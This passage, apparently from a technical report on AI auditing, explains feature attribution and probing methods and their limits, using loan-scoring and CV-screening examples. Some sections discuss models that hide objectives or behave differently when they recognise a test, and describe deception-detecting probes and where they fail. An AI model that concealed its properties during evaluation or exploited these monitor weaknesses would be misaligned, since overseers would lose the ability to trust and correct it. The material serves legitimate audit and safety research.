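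The colour seems to depend on whether the evidence could support the claims that Seth and Sankarapu read into each text. They list SB 53's explicit requirements as a transparency report and the reporting of serious incidents within 15 days. They add the absence of hidden objectives because they think a meaningful report would have to establish it. They acknowledge that the coding is partly normative and that they checked only four entries against the primary legal texts. When they recoded five contested entries, no instrument became fully verifiable, but they still assumed that all the instruments call for claims of absence.

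The count of colours therefore deserves little weight, but the underlying argument is stronger and doesn't depend on the table. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are enough for many claims, such as limits on measured bias or proof that a model can do something. They object to using the same tests to show that a model has no hidden objective or tendency to deceive.

### Why absence is hardest to show

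One pair of CVs can prove that the screening model penalises age. If the two differ only in date of birth and the model rejects only the older applicant, age made the difference. No number of pairs with matching results proves the opposite. Statistics can at least put a limit on the problem. If $n$ randomly chosen pairs show no difference, the true rate $p$ is, with 95% confidence, below the value at which

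$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model treats both CVs the same in all 3,000 test pairs, it could still treat up to about one person in 1,000 differently because of their date of birth. For a model that screens 200,000 people a year, that could mean about 200 people. This calculation assumes that the test CVs resemble the real ones. The pairs differ only in date of birth, but a graduation year or a long career can also reveal a person's age.

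Hidden objectives are worse, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Seth and Sankarapu point out that a model which hides a property during evaluation leaves the same record as one that never had it. In terms of odds,

$$\text{odds after a pass} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{hidden objective})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{no hidden objective})}$$

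Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 1% chance that the screening model secretly favours CVs written by AI. The auditor runs a test that catches nine in ten models that do this and never flags models that don't. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But if a model that favours these CVs would recognise the test and hide the preference, it would pass too, so a pass would leave the chance at 1%.

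Inspecting the loan network's weights can settle whether it uses postcode. If all eight weights on postcode are exactly zero, which anyone can check, postcode cannot affect any score. Training seldom produces exact zeros, so a lender that wants to make this claim should remove the input. Income may still carry information about where people live, so the network could treat areas differently without using postcode. The lender can check for this by measuring the network's performance for different groups.

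Nobody can do the same for the screening model. Seth and Sankarapu think that claims that such a model lacks some property need evidence from inside the model, but that this evidence is not yet sufficient. They propose a voluntary trial in which an independent verifier repeats the provider's internal analyses, applies minimum thresholds that neither party can lower, and publishes the verdict even if the analyses fail.

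### Assessors inside the companies

Some outside evaluators now have much better access than was given under the routine agreements of 2024 and 2025, which the audit gap study took as its baseline. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. EconoTimes put the team at six people and reported that Anthropic can still require some redactions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto METR's published conclusions.

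Under earlier, weaker terms, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report when writing *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have blocked publication, though it redacted nothing. Under the new arrangement, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster.

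METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what it had to leave out. But it also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second analyst would be most useful for that evidence, but no one outside can repeat the work, so readers have to trust METR's judgement.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators employee-like access in September. Critics told NPR that the programme falls well short of this, and Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce accepts no payment for its six-week pilot. It controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not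 publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version of the report.

Apollo Research has six people and four months for its assessment, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the four claims Apollo will assess. Three are claims of absence: that training did not encourage models to subvert human control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, and that models have not attempted it in internal use. The fourth, that any reasoning behind subversion would be detectable, is easier to test because assessors can plant examples and count how many the monitors catch.

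OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. Transluce plans to document its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's published standard for evaluators' minimum operating conditions.

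## Feature attribution: which inputs moved the output

Auditors have the widest choice of ready-made tools for finding which inputs affected a decision. A feature attribution method gives each input, or "feature", a share of the credit or blame for one output. Many of these methods only require running the model on altered inputs, so an auditor can use them without seeing the weights. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a survey of British financial firms in which the most widely used explanation techniques were measures of input importance and a method called SHAP.

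### Dividing a refusal among three inputs

SHAP builds on the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a total among players who produced it together. In the loan network, the players are the inputs income (I), debt (D) and postcode (P). Suppose the lender converts the network's score into a probability of approval and calculates it for one applicant with only some of the inputs known.

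| Inputs known | Approval probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| I | 0.40 |
| D | 0.45 |
| P | 0.50 |
| I and D | 0.20 |
| I and P | 0.35 |
| D and P | 0.45 |
| I, D and P | 0.15 |

The total to divide is the fall from 0.50 to 0.15. Write $v(S)$ for the probability when only the inputs in the set $S$ are known, and $n$ for the number of inputs in the full set $N$. The share of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

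This is just an average. Reveal the three inputs one at a time, note how far the probability moves when income appears, and repeat for all six possible orders. Income moves it by −0.10 when it comes first (two orders), by −0.25 just after debt, by −0.15 just after postcode, and by −0.30 when it comes last (two orders):

$$\phi_I = \frac{2(-0.10) - 0.25 - 0.15 + 2(-0.30)}{6} = -0.20$$

The same calculation gives a share of −0.125 for debt and −0.025 for postcode, and the three shares add up to −0.35. Debt's share doesn't show how much its effect varies. Debt lowers the probability by 0.05 on its own, but by 0.20 once income is known.

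### What goes into each method and what comes out

The number of input combinations grows from 8 with three inputs to more than a million with 20, so SHAP usually runs the model on a sample of combinations and estimates each input's share by regression. The main alternatives to SHAP use different information and produce different kinds of results.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
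| SHAP | The model, one applicant, and other records to fill in missing inputs | A share for each input, adding up to the difference from the average output |
| LIME | The model and slightly altered copies of one applicant | The coefficients of a simple model that imitates the network near that applicant |
| Integrated gradients | The model's slopes, one applicant and a reference applicant | A share for each input, adding up to the difference between the two outputs |
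| Counterfactual explanation | The model, one applicant and a desired outcome | The smallest change to the inputs that produces that outcome |

A LIME explanation holds only for inputs close to the one being explained. For an applicant who earns 40 and owes 10, the loan network's neuron that computes max(0, debt − 0.5 × income) stays at zero when income and debt change slightly. LIME would therefore find that debt has no effect on this neuron, although at that income any debt above 20 would make its output positive.

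Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from a reference applicant $x'$ to the real one $x$, averages the slope of the output along the way, and multiplies it by the distance:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Take the same neuron and an applicant who earns 40 and owes 30, which gives an output of 10. If the reference has no income and no debt, the neuron is on for the whole path from the reference to the applicant, and the shares are −20 for income and +30 for debt. If the reference earns 50 and owes 10, the neuron is on only for the last 40% of the path, and the shares are +2 for income and +8 for debt. Both pairs add up to 10, but the applicant's income lowers the output compared with earning nothing and raises it compared with earning 50. Readers of a technical file can therefore learn almost nothing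 from either income share unless the file also gives the reference.

### "Does it use postcode?" has two answers

Shapley values have a similar problem. A network can't run with income left blank, so someone has to decide what "not known" means. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight versions of the Shapley value that differ only in this decision. Of two common versions, the marginal one fills in missing inputs with values from any other applicants, while the conditional one uses only applicants who match on the known inputs.

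A second model reads only income. In the lender's records, each area has its own income level, so postcode and income carry the same information. Average approval is 0.50, and this applicant gets 0.15.

| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Income known | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Postcode known | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Both known | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| **Income's share** | **−0.35** | **−0.175** |
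| **Postcode's share** | **0** | **−0.175** |

The rows differ only where postcode alone is known. In the conditional version, knowing the postcode reveals the income, so postcode is assigned half the attribution even though the model does not use it.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same effect in a real model. They trained a linear model on the records of 442 diabetes patients. It used only three of the ten inputs, but the conditional version still gave nonzero shares to the other seven. They warn that an analyst checking for fairness could wrongly conclude that a model is sensitive to a forbidden input. The main appeal of the Shapley value is that it is the only division that satisfies a short list of reasonable requirements, one of which is that an unused input gets nothing. They argue that having so many versions makes this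 uniqueness meaningless, which seems right for an auditor.

The conditional version still describes how scores vary with area among the lender's real applicants, which matters if the worry is that people from poor areas get refused. But it can't show which input the network uses. Suppose another network uses only postcode and makes the same decisions on every real applicant. The conditional version would again give −0.175 to each input, while the marginal version would give −0.35 to postcode and 0 to income.

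The marginal version distinguishes these networks by running them on invented applicants, such as a high earner with a low earner's postcode. The network was not trained to give sensible outputs for such combinations, so the resulting shares partly reflect outputs that no real applicant will receive.

*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists another option, the interventional baseline, which follows the causal relationships in the data. In the income-only model, postcode would get −0.175 if where people live determines their income, and 0 if their income determines where they live. The lender would therefore need to work out which causes the other before it could document postcode's attribution.

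Sometimes the lender can avoid the choice by reporting the two inputs together, since income and postcode jointly account for −0.35 under all of these rules. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) supports this approach by proving that shares for groups of inputs can represent some very simple functions of correlated inputs that shares for single inputs can't. The grouped figure is reliable, but it doesn't show whether the network uses postcode, which is what the auditor wanted to know.

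No single rule is best on general quality either. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested the eight versions on five datasets, including German credit records, with logistic regression and boosted decision trees. Filling in zeros did best when they removed the top-ranked inputs and measured how much confidence the model lost. A version that draws on past cases with a chosen outcome did best when they put inputs back, but its shares were among the most sensitive to small changes in the input. They also found that the conditional version reflected correlations in the data more than the model's behaviour.

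### Some attributions barely depend on the model

For images, attribution methods usually produce a heat map over the pixels. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these maps depend on what the network has learned. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the map each time. In another, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those from a properly trained network. If a map hardly changes in these tests, it can't be describing what the network learned.

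Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer, passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed the first test because their maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network was randomized. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that uses no trained model.

Integrated gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird after many blocks of layers had become random. Anyone judging the maps by eye would have noticed little change, even though the ranking of the pixels by signed attribution had almost no correlation with the original once the top layers were random.

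These failures may depend partly on the test images. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes a revised test with several objects in each picture, and guided backpropagation passes it. Scrambling the loan network's 41 numbers and recomputing the shares remains a useful test, because it rules out any method whose shares don't change. A method that passes can still mislead, since passing shows only that it responds to the weights.

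### Methods disagree about the same decision

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 said they had often seen explanation methods give conflicting results for the same prediction. One described a loan refusal in which one method showed a bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against.

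The researchers then measured the disagreement among six methods on tabular, text and image data. One network predicted reoffending from seven inputs. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of these inputs were negatively correlated for multiple defendants, so inputs that one method ranked high tended to be ranked low by the other. Disagreement was generally stronger on the German credit records, which have 20 inputs. For a network that sorts news by topic, the two word rankings matched in less than a tenth of the top 11 positions for most pairs of methods.

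The strongest and weakest agreement between methods both occurred on images. LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of about 0.90 when both used the same large regions of a picture. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages slopes over noisy copies of an image, had a correlation of 0.001 over single pixels.

Attribution methods still disagree when applied to newer language models. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026) examines a model that screens speech transcripts for signs of dementia. Of the 20 tokens that integrated gradients ranked highest, SHAP assigned the same direction to only 11, about as many as expected by chance.

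Two attribution methods can disagree and both be correct. For the applicant who earns 40 and owes 30, the slope of the neuron's output with respect to income is −0.5, while integrated gradients with the second reference gives income +2. The first number describes the effect of a small raise, and the second compares the applicant with someone who earns more. Either becomes misleading if a provider documents it as "the importance of income". Practitioners don't seem to have a good way of choosing between methods. In 86% of the responses to a follow-up survey by Krishna and colleagues, they used an arbitrary rule or didn't know how to decide.

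### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Applicants mostly want to know what would happen if something changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that, for a large family of methods, the shares can be useless for predicting this. For example, a large negative share for income doesn't necessarily mean that earning more would help.

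Two properties, completeness and linearity, define this family. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the reference cases. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's share depends only on that input's function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, which people usually consider advantages.

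A model with income as its only input shows why completeness causes trouble. Suppose the applicant earns 40, the reference earns 60, and the model gives both a 0.50 chance of approval. Completeness then requires income's share to be zero. The model might be flat between 40 and 60, or the chance of approval might rise steeply just above 40 and fall back before 60. A small raise would do nothing in the first case and help a lot in the second, but income's share is zero in both.

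Bilodeau and colleagues prove this in general. Choose any behaviour near the applicant and any value for the share, and some model has both. The model class has to be rich enough to contain functions made of straight pieces, as networks like the loan network are if they are large enough, and some reference cases have to lie outside the neighbourhood of interest. Now suppose an analyst uses the shares to test for some local behaviour. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behaviour when it is there, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting that it isn't. The theorem says

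$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip already achieves 0.5 for both, so the shares can't guarantee anything better.

This is a worst-case result, because it judges the test by the least favourable model in the class. Real training might avoid such models, so the researchers also ran experiments on eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They trained ten networks on each, took 20 cases, and moved one input at a time by up to a tenth of its range to measure its actual effect on the output. They then used the shares to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

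SHAP does calculate its shares correctly. They add up, and for a linear model they also give the right local answer. The theorem also no longer applies if the lender knows more about the model, for example because it built the network so that approval can never fall as income rises. Without such knowledge, a share is the wrong evidence for advice on what to change.

The better evidence is simple: change the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues show how many runs this takes. Suppose a sensitive model's output changes by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere within a distance $\delta$, and never changes more than $L$ times as fast as the input. Then $n$ random runs detect the sensitivity with probability

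$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and never raise a false alarm. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, five runs detect it 92% of the time. For ten inputs that may change together, the number rises to roughly 20,000. That is nothing for the loan network, though it could be expensive for a large language model.

### Attribution for language models

Attribution is even harder for the screening model, which is a language model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that for language models, it isn't settled what counts as the output or the inputs. The output could be the probability of the word "reject", of the whole reply, or of a correct assessment. The inputs could be tokens, sentences, or whole documents, including the instructions that the screening company adds to every CV. Different choices give different explanations of the same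 rejection.

Removing an input is also more likely to have side effects in a text than in a table. Deleting the sentence about a candidate's job from 2019 to 2022, for example, leaves a three-year gap in the CV. The model may give the candidate a lower score because of the gap, and the method will attribute the difference to the job.

A CV of 40 sentences also has about a trillion possible combinations of sentences, too many to calculate exact Shapley values, so analysts have to approximate them. *llmSHAP* (2025) examines which of Shapley's requirements still hold for language models, which can give different replies to the same text. If the analyst stores the first reply to each combination and reuses it, the shares still add up and sentences with identical effects still get identical shares. A faster method that looks at only a few neighbouring pieces of text at a time guarantees neither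 property, so documentation that calls its results "Shapley values" is misleading.

A language model's own output also becomes part of its input. When the screening model writes "Reject: no leadership experience", each new word depends on both the CV and the words already written, so much of the credit for "leadership" may go to "Reject" and "no". *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) says such a result can be correct, but calls it the "self-attribution fallacy" to treat it as an account of what in the prompt mattered. To measure the CV's influence, the analyst has to hold the generated words fixed and divide the credit among the words of the prompt only. Even then, the result applies only to the next word given everything written so far, so the earlier decision to reject needs its own attribution.

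### Scoring the methods against the AI Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) rank ten methods in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, which may help a provider choose one for its technical documentation. They score each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties, decide which properties each provision of the Act requires, and combine the two into a score between 0 and 1. SHAP scores highest for Annex IV, at 0.76.

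SHAP gets 5 points for including only inputs that influence the output, 5 for including all such inputs, and 3 for covering the model's full rationale. Its faithfulness score is therefore 13 out of 15, or 0.87. It scores 0.80 for robustness and 0.60 for level of detail, so its average across the three is 0.76.

The scores are less precise than their decimal places make them look. ChatGPT 4o drafted them, and the three researchers then revised every one, using published studies rather than new experiments. They say that a method's score is meaningful only relative to the other nine methods and does not prove compliance. In a sensitivity analysis, they varied the weight of the legal requirements, and the rankings held. They did not vary the methods' scores, which are most open to dispute.

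SHAP's two top marks for faithfulness don't fit the theorems well. It gets them on condition that its values are exact rather than approximated. But in the income-only model, an exact calculation with the conditional rule attributes part of the output to postcode, which has no influence on it. A score of 5 is supposed to exclude this false positive. The marginal rule avoids it, but Sovrano and colleagues give all versions of SHAP a single score.

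SHAP's score of 5 for leaving nothing out is harder to defend under any rule. An input's share can be exactly zero even when small changes to that input alter the output, as in the example with incomes of 40 and 60. LIME scores only 2 on the same property, yet it sometimes beat SHAP at detecting local effects in the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues. LIME has other weaknesses, including unstable results, so the overall order may still be reasonable. But a provider can't conclude from it that SHAP will reveal every input that matters.

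### What exact attributions are good for

The loan network is far better suited to attribution than the screening model. It has only three inputs, so the lender can run all eight combinations of them against, say, 500 past applicants in about 4,000 runs. This calculation has no sampling error, and anyone with the same weights and 500 records will get the same shares.

The lender still has to choose the 500. For a credit refusal, people who passed at or slightly above the cut-off are a good choice, because American rules already allow lenders to compare a refused applicant with them. On a scorecard, marginal Shapley values reproduce that comparison exactly. An applicant who falls 25 points short of those people's average on income and 5 points short on debt has shares of −25 and −5. So the lender can use Shapley values to extend a familiar calculation to a network that doesn't award points.

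This is the strongest case for attribution. Compared with these 500 people, and with missing inputs filled in from their records, income accounts for most of the shortfall. That claim is narrow and true, and the network does use income. The lender should avoid the conditional rule here, because with it a refusal letter could give postcode as a reason even though the model never uses it.

Percentages need more care because shares can have opposite signs. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote a sample explanation from international insurance supervisors, which tells a customer that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium. In the first loan example, income would have a 57% impact. But with the shares of +30 and −20 that integrated gradients gave with the reference at zero, debt would account for 300% of the output and income for −200%. It is safer to report the shares themselves, along with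 the reference.

If the letter also advises the applicant on what to change, the lender should work out that advice separately by rerunning the network with different inputs. The smallest change that would reverse the decision isn't always useful advice, since applicants can't change their age and few will move house to get a loan.

### Which audit questions attribution answers

Attribution can show which inputs counted in a decision if the documentation specifies the output, the inputs, the reference cases and the rule for missing values. The documentation should also identify the exact version of the model, because retraining the network from a different random start may change the attributions.

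Attribution can show that a network uses a forbidden factor, but not that it ignores one. If an exact marginal calculation gives postcode any nonzero share, the network uses postcode, since an unused input would get exactly zero. But an input the network uses can still get a share of zero, because effects in opposite directions can cancel out. A zero share for postcode also doesn't rule out that the network treats areas differently through income.

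The shares also don't show the internal steps. The −0.125 for debt in the first example doesn't show that debt matters much more once income is known, or which neurons combine the two. Barez and colleagues consider attribution useful for debugging and for deciding where to look first in an audit, but insufficient for explaining the internal computation. Analysts have to examine the activations to explain that.

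## Probing: what information the network holds

The screening model has no field for an applicant's sex, but a CV can reveal it without a name or a title. For *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) turned 100 neutral CVs for jobs in Singapore into 4,000 variants that differed in details such as languages, hobbies and volunteering. Language models could infer ethnicity from the languages alone, and hobbies and activities helped them infer gender. An auditor who suspects that the screening model does the same can look for this information with a probe, a small classifier that predicts one property from the model's activations.

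### Fitting a linear probe

The auditor needs CVs from applicants whose sex is on record, say 1,000 men and 1,000 women. They run each CV through the screening model, choose one layer, and save the activations at the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole text. This gives a list $h$ of several thousand numbers for each applicant. The auditor labels each list 1 for a woman or 0 for a man, and fits a logistic classifier to 1,400 of them:

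$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $w$ holds one weight for each activation, $b$ is a constant, and $p$ is the estimated probability that the applicant is a woman. For example, if $w \cdot h + b$ is 2, $p$ is 0.88. Fitting changes only $w$ and $b$, not the screening model.

The auditor then tries the probe on the other 600 CVs. If the probe gets 90% of them right, where guessing would get 50%, the activations at that layer contain information about sex. A poor result doesn't show that the network lacks this information, because it could be in another layer or in a form that a weighted sum can't pick up.

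### Present is not the same as used

Suppose one neuron in the loan network responds only to postcode, and training has left that neuron with a weight of zero in the final score. A probe could read the area from the neuron's activation, but the neuron would not affect the score. The auditor can see the zero because the network has only 41 numbers. In the screening model, nobody can tell by reading the weights whether later layers use the information in an earlier one. The model might represent an applicant's sex and use it only to write phrases such as "her experience" in its reasons.

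Barez and colleagues therefore accept probes as a way to audit a model for sensitive information, but not as evidence that the model uses that information. A probe for sex may instead be detecting something correlated with sex, such as occupation. If most of the nurses in the sample are women, a probe that detects nursing will predict sex fairly well.

### Control tasks

A flexible enough probe can also learn the answers by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on ELMo, an early language model, using probes that labelled each word as a noun, a verb or another of 45 types. For comparison they invented a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears. The activations can't contain labels that the researchers made up afterwards, so a probe can succeed only by memorising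 which label goes with which word. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The second probe's slightly higher accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo because that probe could memorise almost anything. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced its accuracy.

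The choice of control matters. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is unlike real language because it always gives a word like "love" the same label, even though the word can be a noun or a verb. Newer work designs the control to test for the shortcut a probe is likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position in a chain of reasoning, to check whether its probes were only recognising the position. All 50 main probes beat that control.

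The auditor of the screening model could shuffle the sex labels among applicants with the same occupation. A probe can do well on the shuffled labels only by recognising occupations, so if it does better on the real labels, it must be detecting something else as well. This comparison would show whether the probe relies only on occupations such as nursing, but it wouldn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds.

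### Removing the information and watching the output

To test for use, the analyst has to change the activations while the model is running. The weights $w$ of a linear probe define a direction, and subtracting the part of $h$ that lies along it leaves the probe with nothing to read:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

With weights (1, 1), the activations (3, 4) become (−0.5, 0.5). Their weighted sum is now zero, and the same treatment would make it zero for every other applicant. The model then finishes its computation from the altered activations. If its recommendations change, the information probably mattered, but if they don't, the model may hold a second copy elsewhere.

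In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested language models that chose whom to interview, comparing pairs of CVs with names that signalled different races or genders. With a simple prompt and an instruction not to discriminate, the models treated the CVs in each pair almost equally. Adding a real company's name, location and description of its culture brought back gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, in favour of Black and female candidates.

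The researchers then averaged the activations for each group on a separate, artificial dataset and used the difference between the two averages as the direction for race or gender. At every layer and token, they moved the activation along this direction to the midpoint between the two groups. The gap usually fell below 1 point and never exceeded 2.5. It also shrank when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, even though the directions came from other kinds of clues.

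This is good evidence that the models use these directions. General damage to a model could also have closed the gap, for example by making it reject everyone, but average acceptance rates in the unbiased settings changed by at most 1.8%. The four models lost between 0.1 and 3.7 points on a broad test of knowledge. The method needs some care, however, because simply deleting the directions left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

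### Removing enough without removing too much

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured how complete and selective such edits are. An edit is complete if it fully changes the target property and selective if it leaves other properties alone. (Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" for a different quantity.) An edit meant to remove information about sex is incomplete if it leaves other clues to sex in place. It is unselective if it also removes information about nursing qualifications, and the analyst could then mistake the effect of losing the qualifications for an effect of sex.

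They tested BERT, another early language model, on sentences such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door". The verb should agree with "boy" and not with "keys". The edits targeted the grammatical number of the subject, and separately trained probes checked what had happened to both nouns. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, $2CS/(C+S)$, which is low if either one is low. These are the results for four of the six methods in BERT's last layer, each at its best setting:

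| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Switches singular and plural along linear directions | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Switches them using a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Removes the property along linear directions | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes the property along linear directions | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

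Increasing the strength of an edit eventually made it less selective, and no method was reliable in every layer. Switching a property worked much better than removing it, although AlterRep and INLP used the same classifiers. Canby and colleagues suggest this is because no English sentence has a subject without grammatical number, so removal creates activations that match no possible input. Removal may work better for an applicant's sex, because a CV can be written without any hint of it.

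*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports a newer method that achieved perfect completeness on Llama 3 8B and mostly higher reliability than AlterRep and FGSM. But all these scores come from additional probes, which also have limits. A provider that files a removal test result should therefore also file the edit's completeness and selectivity.

### Probes that detect deception

A probe can work as a monitor whether or not the model uses the information it detects, as long as that information reliably accompanies the behaviour being monitored. This makes probes attractive for detecting deception, which the text of a reply may not reveal. The best-known figures come from a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Seth and Sankarapu report that the study's linear probes separated honest from strategically deceptive replies with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999. AUROC is the probability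 that a randomly chosen deceptive reply scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also report that the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies while raising a false alarm on 1% of the honest ones.

Even at that accuracy, most of the probe's alarms will be false if deception is rare. Suppose 100 of a model's 100,000 outputs are deceptive and the probe catches 95 of them.

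| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are real, or about 9%. The probe is still useful, because a person can check 1,094 outputs much faster than 100,000. But a provider that automatically treated every alarm as deception would be wrong ten times out of eleven. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 honest outputs with no false alarms.

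A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a probe works at such strict settings. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification by AI agents and reported an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the cases, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. If it performed the same way at the 1% setting on the 100,000 outputs, it would raise 19 true alarms and 999 false ones. The probe also read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed transcripts of Gemini's work, so it can detect signs of falsification in the transcript but can't show what happened inside Gemini.

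### What happens in new settings

Error rates also depend on the kind of deception in the test. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes on four language models told to lie about simple facts. With the most data and access to all the layers under study, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on new examples of the same kind of lie. They averaged 0.67 on other kinds, such as denying knowledge to a user who states a harmful purpose. Probes on two of the models did no better than chance on one kind, in which a model facing a harmful request picks an answer it wouldn't normally give.

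More training examples often made this worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had learned details of one type of lie, perhaps including traces of the instruction to deceive.

Their results on access are more encouraging. For lies of the kind used in training, 100 transcripts with one hidden layer gave an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.90 for 3,000 transcripts with no hidden layers. Adding more hidden layers helped little on most of the models. An auditor who can't get the full weights could therefore ask for the activations of the layer nearest the output.

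von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for what lie detectors pick up instead of lies. They had models play characters such as a flat-earther, and counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says in its normal role. At first each false answer followed the character's prompt and each true answer followed a neutral one, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the prompt. The researchers then placed both answers after the same character prompt.

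In another test, the model had to work out 7 + 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, and the false one, "[11]", followed it. The table gives the AUROC of three earlier probes and a new one on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Probe | Different prompts | Same prompt | Truth breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
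| Trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Reads the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The first two probes in the table follow designs by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. A score far below 0.5 means the probe ranks true answers as more suspicious than false ones. These probes had apparently learned to treat disobedience as dishonesty, because truthful answers are also obedient in most training data.

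The new probe avoids this because its training data include questions that the model is told to answer falsely. The researchers chose the data to remove that weakness, so the probe's perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising. The "same prompt" result is better evidence. The researchers expect that other misleading patterns remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on all three tests for misleading patterns, but scored 0.17 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

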